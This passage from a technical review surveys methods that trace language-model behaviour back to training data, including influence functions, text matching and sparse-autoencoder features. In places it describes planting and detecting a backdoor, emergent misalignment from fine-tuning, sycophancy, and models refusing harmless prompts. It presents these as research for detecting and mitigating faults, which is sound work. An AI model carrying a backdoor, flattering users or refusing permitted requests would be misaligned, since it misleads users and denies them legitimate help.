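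$$\text{overlap}(z) \approx a + b\,I(z) + c\,I(z)^2.$$

A large positive $c$ means that pairs with strong influence in either direction tend to have high overlap. On average, $c$ was about 0.0033 for HANS pairs, whichever answer the model gave, and 0.0007 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. The model therefore seems to rely on overlap much less in ordinary text than in a test designed to exploit it. When the researchers negated the hypothesis, $c$ for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the value for negation words rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

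A person has to think of the relation before testing for it, as with edited texts. Han and colleagues also caution that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. Influential pairs might have high overlap for another reason, for example because gradients tend to match texts with the same format.

### The form of a question

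Pezeshkpour and colleagues found another pattern that spans several words in BoolQ, a set of passages with yes-or-no questions. The training questions that most influenced an error often had the same form as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?". Consistent with this, the small word classifier gave "same" one of its ten highest weights for half of the test questions that contained the word.

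The finding was checked by rewording the test questions. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X and Y the same?" shouldn't affect the answer, but 10% of predictions changed. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of predictions changed.

The model handles these questions badly, but that doesn't show that training questions of the same form caused the problem. A model that had never learned what "different" means here could fail in the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that the pattern doesn't quite fit their definition of an artifact, because the form of the question isn't linked to a particular answer.

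### Nine students look for inserted faults

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could use these methods to find a fault. Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models each completed three tasks. Each task involved a different attribution method and a different kind of fault, paired at random.

The researchers created three faults by altering IMDB reviews. For the first, they inserted neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" and "bizarre" into positive training reviews. For the second, they replaced names in positive reviews with six common first names. For the third, they changed pronouns so that male pronouns appeared only in positive reviews and female ones only in negative reviews. These words no longer indicated the label in the test reviews, so the model made mistakes.

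In each task, a student saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could type new text to see what the model predicted. The student then named the words most likely to be responsible and the label associated with them.

| What the students saw | Inserted words identified | Correct label given | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
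| Test reviews with highlights | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlights | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Highlights made training reviews much more useful. Without them, most students gave up early. This supports the case for looking inside training examples, since people struggle to work out for themselves why a long review was influential.

The hybrid's advantage over highlights on the test reviews is less certain. The study had nine students and reported no margin of error, so a few lucky guesses could account for part of the gap between 31.6% and 47.0%. Random pairing could also have given the hybrid more of the easy faults. Students using the hybrid tried more texts and spent two minutes longer, perhaps because it gave them better ideas to test, but the extra effort may itself have helped.

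The task was also easier than a real investigation. The researchers told the students to look for specific words whose presence or absence was linked to the label, and the inserted words almost determined the label in the training data. A developer facing an unknown fault wouldn't know whether to look for a word, a relation between sentences or something else.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their approach is that it needs a suitable validation set. The hybrids explain predictions on particular inputs, so someone has to supply inputs that show the fault. The film-review test used only reviews with ratings, and HANS consists entirely of pairs with complete overlap. If a developer's test data contain the same artifact as the training data, a model that relies on it will usually be right, leaving few errors to investigate. The researchers suggest asking annotators to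 build difficult examples while interacting with the model.

### Heatmaps on real pretraining text

Grosse and colleagues applied token heatmaps to pretraining text on a much larger scale, using models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some more influential passages than the ones they found.

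The larger model's results were much more interesting. In one query, an AI assistant rejects a proposal to trade harm for helpfulness and warns of "a race to the bottom". The smallest model's top passage is about parody and misinformation and shares little with the query except that phrase. The largest model's top passage is about designing an AI agent's objectives so that it doesn't cause harm. A keyword search could have found the first passage but might well have missed the second.

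The heatmaps that the team published had passed through a filter. Passages whose influence fell on very few tokens often looked irrelevant, so the team set them aside as spurious. If $a$ is the list of token scores in a passage, their measure of concentration is

$$\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|a\|_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}.$$

The measure equals 1 when one token has all the influence, 0.71 when two tokens share it equally and 0.58 when three do. The cut-off was 2/3, so the filter removed passages in which one or two tokens had nearly all the influence. Grosse and colleagues don't know whether such passages reflect errors in the method or real influence. The filter may make the heatmaps look more sensible than they would without it, and it could discard a passage in which a single word mattered.

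The team also hired crowdworkers to read the top passages for seven queries, and the workers rated most of these passages relevant. This is encouraging, but the workers could judge only what a passage meant, not how it affected the model.

Even the top passages had small estimated effects. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the output by about 2.7, and no passage scored that high for any of the eight queries in one analysis. The passage about designing objectives scored 0.126, so one more copy would make the assistant's answer only about 13% more likely. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many passages contributed to each output. Deleting one highlighted sentence would probably have little effect, then, even if the heatmap were perfectly accurate.

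The assistant's answers also came from a larger, fine-tuned model, while the influence scores came from models that had only been pretrained. The heatmaps may help explain how such answers became possible, but not why the assistant gave them.

A pattern in these passages led the team to run its experiments on word order. Some of the test texts were about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of Astrobia. When the name came before the words about the presidency, the influence score was low, and deleting those words did not change it. The remaining influence apparently came from the name alone.

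### What a text match proves

Text-matching tools can search far more data because they don't calculate influence. OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues, compares a response from the language model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. The main part of the search takes about 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. From each point in the response, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. For a typical response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23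 runs.

For each run, the tool retrieves up to ten training documents and ranks them with BM25. When GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Many of the matches are therefore only loosely related to the response as a whole.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, so the model could have learned them there. If the motorcycle model repeated the abusive comment word for word, a tool like this could find the page and the exact sentence. It couldn't show that deleting the sentence would have prevented the abuse, because the model might have learned it from other copies or similar comments. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as evidence that the response is true.

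Other researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from the matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a way to identify "memorised content". *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral reasoning in six languages and describes the matches as "the data used by the model to generate a response". For Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, 72% to 78% of the retrieved material came from DCLM, a large collection of web pages. But a collection that supplies much of the training text will also supply many accidental matches, so the figure is weak evidence of where the model learned its moral judgements.

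Relevant training data may also have little effect. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), researchers sampled 3,000 fine-tuning examples for an OLMo model and found that 5% to 8% were about mathematics. But the model scored only 8.5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 80.6% for a Llama model.

Finding no match doesn't rule out a source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many programs share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another method.

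A different problem is that searches for harmful phrases can return harmless text. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, prepared for a Swiss language model, and also searched part of an English collection. Among the top five phrase matches for "vaccines cause autism" in the English text, one page has the claim as a question with the answer "No", and another is about a court that found no evidence for it. A search for "transtrenders", an insult aimed at transgender people, returned an investment firm called Transtrend because the index reduces words to their stems.

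Counting matches therefore overstates how much harmful text a corpus contains. It is also an unreliable measure of how that text influences a model, since training on a page that rejects a false claim may still make the model more likely to produce the claim's words.

### Audits of real corpora

No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used token-level attribution to look for unknown faults in a real corpus. IF-GUIDE came close, but its target, toxicity, was chosen in advance.

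Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, carried out a token-level audit without influence scores. They trained a tokenizer on a small sample of a corpus. The tokenizer builds a vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, so an advertising phrase or other spam that becomes a single token must be common in the sample. They found widespread but uneven pollution and released more than 630,000 token records with explanations. The audit does not show how the corpora's contents affect a model trained on them.

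*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) provides the retraining that the older case studies lacked, though for whole sentences instead of tokens. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of real text. They then removed every sentence that had a certain grammatical feature or expressed a certain fact, and trained again. If only the original model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", the removed sentences had probably taught it the rule. The researchers could then check whether those sentences ranked highly by influence score.

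One of their scores subtracts a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. The two versions differ only in the feature under study, so this should cancel influence from their shared subject matter.

The highly ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some didn't contain the feature or fact in question. Such sentences may still be ranked correctly, so a developer can't dismiss one just because it looks irrelevant. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which removing influential sentences without the grammatical feature reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

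*GRASP* (2026), which presents an attribution method for pretraining data, recommends that audits using such scores report the scores' uncertainty and include negative controls. One possible control is to trace a behaviour the model could not have learned from the corpus and check whether the method still produces convincing highlights. *GRASP* also warns that publishing detailed attribution tables could expose private text from the corpus.

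## Attribution to features the model has learned

Some faults are not tied to particular words. A model may flatter its users in different words each time, and the training examples that taught it to do so may share no vocabulary. Token scores for one flattering reply could then mostly reflect where the model learned that reply's wording. Some researchers therefore work with learned features, such as a direction in the model's internal activity that represents flattery. They either ask which training data strengthened a feature, or still ask which examples influenced a reply and use features to describe what those examples have in common.

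### Sparse autoencoders

Many single units in a network seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that re-expresses a model's activity as features that are easier to name. At each token it takes the vector $h$ from one layer, computes a list of feature activities $s$ and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,s + c.$$

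ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original while letting only a few features be active at once, so each feature has to capture a recurring pattern. For example, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) turns vectors of 3,072 numbers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into 12,288 features, about 40 of which are active at each token.

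The autoencoder learns features without a preset list of concepts. Afterwards, a person or another language model names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is an informed guess.

### Influence on an internal direction

The influence function works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use this to replace the probability of an output with the activity of a concept. Let $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the activity at layer $\ell$ when the model processes a text $x$, and let $v$ be the concept's direction. With the sign convention used so far, the formula becomes

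$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big[v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

A positive score means that giving the training example $z$ more weight would make the concept more active on $x$. The method still needs a text $x$, for which Kowal and colleagues use the responses in which the fine-tuned model shows the trait most strongly. Concept-level methods for image generators can instead define a concept by comparing two prompts.

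They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half sound and half flawed. The flawed halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or arithmetic mistakes. They then removed the examples that each attribution method ranked highest or lowest, retrained the models, and had a language model score the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

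On Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples ranked highest could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. Removing the top examples had the opposite effect to keeping only those examples, which is good evidence for the ranking. For sycophancy in Qwen, however, a method that needs less compute did better than Concept Influence on two of the datasets.

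Kowal and colleagues also tried to find a fault without knowing what it was. They planted a backdoor in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, then looked for features that had appeared during fine-tuning. To find them, they used crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and allow comparison between versions of a model. Influence on those features identified the backdoor's training examples with an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Someone usually has to supply a query that shows the fault, and this method could help with that problem, but a backdoor in such a small model is an easy case.

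### Persona vectors and a cheaper score

Work on persona vectors in 2025 had already flagged training data without computing influence. A persona vector is a direction associated with a character trait. As Kowal and colleagues describe the method, it compares the training response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the response $y'$ that the model gives before fine-tuning:

$$P(x,y) = v^\top\big[a_\ell(x,y) - a_\ell(x,y')\big].$$

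A high score means the training response expresses the trait more strongly than the model's own response does. Vector Filter, a version that uses even less compute, leaves out $y'$ and needs only one forward pass per example.

Kowal and colleagues derive both scores from the influence formula by simplifying it. If the Hessian is dropped, the chain rule gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -\,v^\top M g, \qquad M = J(x)\,J(z)^\top,$$

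where $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's activity, and $J$ is the table of how that activity changes with each parameter. The matrix $M$ therefore measures how far a parameter update made on the training example carries over to the text $x$. The cheaper scores replace $M$ with the identity matrix and then replace $-g$ with a difference in activity, or with the activity alone.

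This removes the only part of the expression that connects training on one text to behaviour on another. The resulting score measures how much a response expresses a trait, which may differ from how much a model would learn the trait from it. In the experiments, the scores that take less compute did well when the flawed data resembled the trait, as with bad medical advice. But when the flaws were arithmetic mistakes, which don't look evil, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

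The faster scores are still useful for screening. Vector Filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. Kowal and colleagues also used Vector Filter on a real collection of assistant conversations and fine-tuned a model on the 5% it rated safest. That model had an "evil" score of 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for a model trained on the whole collection, and the two did equally well on a conversation test.

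### Influence on an internal unit

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) was an early attempt to trace concepts, such as snakes in images, to training data, and built on datamodels and TRAK. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply a similar idea to single units of a language model. They choose a function $f_u$ that measures how well the unit $u$ does its job, and compute influence using only that unit's own parameters $\theta_u$:

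$$\mathcal{I}_u(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_u} f_u(\theta)^\top\, H_u^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_u} L(z,\theta).$$

Chen and colleagues' main example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue repeated patterns. If "Cedar queue" appeared earlier in a text and "Cedar" appears again, the head raises the probability of "queue". To measure this, they repeat random blocks of tokens and record how strongly the head promotes the right continuation.

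In one study, researchers trained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored the influence of training samples from the period when an attention head develops. They then repeated that part of training, ignoring or duplicating up to about a tenth of the samples. Ignoring the most influential samples delayed the head's development, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same to random samples had little effect. This is stronger causal evidence than most feature-level studies provide, since it includes both retraining and a random control.

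The influential samples were often highly repetitive, such as XML code, database rows and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg", and a search by topic would not have connected them. But models trained without them eventually developed induction heads of similar strength, and the heads continued to develop even when training excluded 95% of all samples. The influential samples therefore mostly affected how quickly the induction heads developed.

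Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only one unit's parameters misses data that affected the unit indirectly, by changing earlier parts of the network. They applied the method to sparse autoencoder features, but only in preliminary experiments with example texts, and their evidence from retraining is for attention heads.

### Describing influential data by shared features

A list of influential examples doesn't show what made them influential, and readers may see the patterns they expect. Kowal and colleagues therefore group training examples by the autoencoder features they activate and compute the influence of each group.

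One test used a query to which the fine-tuned Qwen model responds by recommending violent revenge, though it also mentions identity checks and privacy. The groups of training data with the most influence on the output's probability were about legal terms, tax relief and food. Those with the most influence on the "evil" direction, as measured by Concept Influence, were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but this ratio means little because Concept Influence predicts a change in the model's internal activity, while the other score predicts a change in an output's probability.

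Retraining the model without the most influential groups reduced "evil" more when the groups were chosen by Concept Influence, so the groups are useful for more than summarising the data. However, they are very broad, and the top fifth of the features covered about 70% of the training examples. The autoencoder also came from a Gemma model rather than the Qwen model, so its features show how Gemma would sort the data, which may not match what Qwen learned from it.

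*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses features to describe data from reinforcement learning. Its method, I-PPO, scores each response that a model generates during training by the dot product of the response's gradient and the gradient from a set of worked solutions that people prefer. I-PPO discards responses with negative scores and gives more weight to those with high scores.

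The tests of I-PPO covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, physics and questions about everyday behaviour. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of correct responses from LLaMA-3-8B rose from 55.7% with the standard algorithm, PPO, to 68.3% with I-PPO. In a separate test on the smallest model, I-PPO worked better than discarding a random half of the responses. These results suggest that the scores are useful, but I-PPO doesn't always discard half the responses, so the two methods in the random comparison may have trained on different amounts of data.

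Shu and colleagues introduced features only afterwards, when they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on responses from Qwen2.5-3B. They represented each whole response as one vector. GPT-5 then named each feature after reading the 15 responses that activated it most. Its names for the five features most often active in positively scored responses described explicit, step-by-step working. The names for the five most often active in negatively scored responses mostly described errors, such as taking a percentage of the wrong quantity.

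This agrees with their other analysis, in which GPT-4o looked for bad reasoning behind correct answers. Among the smallest model's correct mathematics responses, GPT-4o found skipped steps in 30% of those with negative scores and 19% of those with positive scores. But format may explain part of the difference. One of the five positive features responds to a final answer on its own line in the format the prompt requests, and Kim and colleagues found that gradients can match because two texts share a format. Shu and colleagues didn't retrain without the responses that activate a given feature, so the labels describe the groups but don't show what made the responses useful. The features also can't identify a particular step in the reasoning, because each response has only one vector.

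### Tracing refusals through a simplified model

Refusing a request depends on many features at once. Habibi and colleagues therefore build a simple model of how the features relate to refusal and ask how each training example would change it. Their method has four steps:

1. Select 75 features whose average activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from those features.
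3. Take one training step on a single pair of prompt and response.
4. Measure the changes in the features and in the log-probability on thousands of test prompts, and calculate how the regression's weights would change.

If $X$ holds the feature activities and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the weights are $W = U^{-1}X^\top Y$, with $U = X^\top X + \lambda I$. Let $R = Y - XW$ be the errors the regression makes. For a small training step, the weights change by approximately

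$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big[\Delta X^\top R + X^\top(\Delta Y - \Delta X\,W)\big].$$

The terms with $\Delta X$ come from changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the term with $\Delta Y$ comes from changes in its tendency to refuse.

A feature's weight can rise, making the feature seem more closely associated with refusal, even when the model is no more likely to refuse. Suppose there is one prompt and one feature, the feature's activity is 2, the log-probability is −5 and $\lambda = 1$. The weight is $2 \times (-5)/(2^2+1) = -2$. If training raises the log-probability to −4, the weight rises to −1.6. But if training only raises the feature's activity to 2.5, the weight also rises, to −1.72.

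The simple model also does poorly at predicting whether a prompt will be refused or answered. It was right for 67.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.6% for always guessing "refused". On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right for 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions apply to this simplified model and miss anything it leaves out.

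The analysis covered 200 training pairs, half refusals of harmful requests and half ordinary helpful answers. In one pair, the model refuses to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, training on this pair strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes. It also strengthened the link between refusal and descriptions of religious or ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and copyright requests.

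Some of this apparent spillover could come from the regression's lack of a constant term. The log-probabilities it fits are often near −28, and it can reach such values only by giving negative weights to active features, regardless of what they detect. A training step that made "I can't" more likely on most prompts would then raise many weights at once.

Habibi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with and without suspicious pairs. In one version they removed 86 pairs that a rule based on the scores had flagged. In another they removed 34 refusals because none of the features these pairs affected most was both relevant to the prompt and pushed in the right direction, as judged by a person. A language model then graded the responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The published rates correspond to these counts:

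| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Without the 86 pairs flagged by rule | 96 | 36 |
| Without the 34 pairs flagged by a person | 96 | 28 |

Removing the 34 refusals prevented ten unnecessary refusals but also one necessary one. Removing any 34 refusals might have made the model less inclined to refuse, and the experiment had no control in which refusals were removed at random. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they used only one random seed. The method also scores whole pairs, so it doesn't show which words in the warthog example had the unwanted effect.

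### A model trained with named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text, one chunk at a time. They then trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to use these concepts in its predictions, so they did not have to name features afterwards. The model's score for each possible output token splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and a remainder.

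Steerling can also trace an output to training data by retrieving what Madsen and colleagues call "similar training data". Similarity can show that a training passage and an output involve the same concepts, but it doesn't estimate how the model would have differed if it had been trained without the passage.

To correct a fault, a developer strengthens or weakens a concept inside the model without retraining. If the fault disappears, that is evidence that the concept affected the output, but not that the retrieved training passages caused the fault. Testing whether they did would require retraining the model without them.

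### Mixed and mislabelled features

A list of named concepts is much easier to read than a list of long documents, but the names can be wrong. One feature in Habibi and colleagues' analysis responds to requests for conspiracy stories among harmful prompts and to email subject lines among harmless ones. If a training pair strengthens this feature, the feature's name doesn't show which use the pair affected. Another of the ten most heavily weighted features had "no coherent semantic theme". Two researchers rated the automatic labels for 25 features and gave them an average score of 0.76 out of 1.

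A reasonable-looking score for a feature isn't much reassurance either. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of measuring whether features in vision models match human concepts. Only the paper's own two measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Some saliency maps have a similar problem, since they look convincing even after someone has randomised the network's weights.

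### From a feature back to the text

Suppose the motorcycle model starts to sound contemptuous without repeating any particular insult. Concept Influence might identify the page that strengthened a "contempt" direction, but a developer would still need to find the passage responsible on that page.

A sparse autoencoder computes features at every token, so it can highlight where on a page a feature such as "contempt" is active. *ConceptScope* (2025) does something similar for image patches when describing bias in datasets. These highlights show where a concept appears, which isn't necessarily the part that influenced the model. RepT's token scores have the same limit.

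Influence on a feature can be divided among tokens more directly. Changing the query from an output to a direction changes only the query gradient, so the training gradient is still a sum over token positions. Grosse and colleagues' method for scoring positions would therefore also work here, with the same uncertainty about what a highlighted token means. Kowal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues score only whole examples or groups of them. A direct test would be to ignore the highest-scoring tokens during training and see whether this weakens the feature more than ignoring the same number of tokens chosen at random or by the feature's activity.
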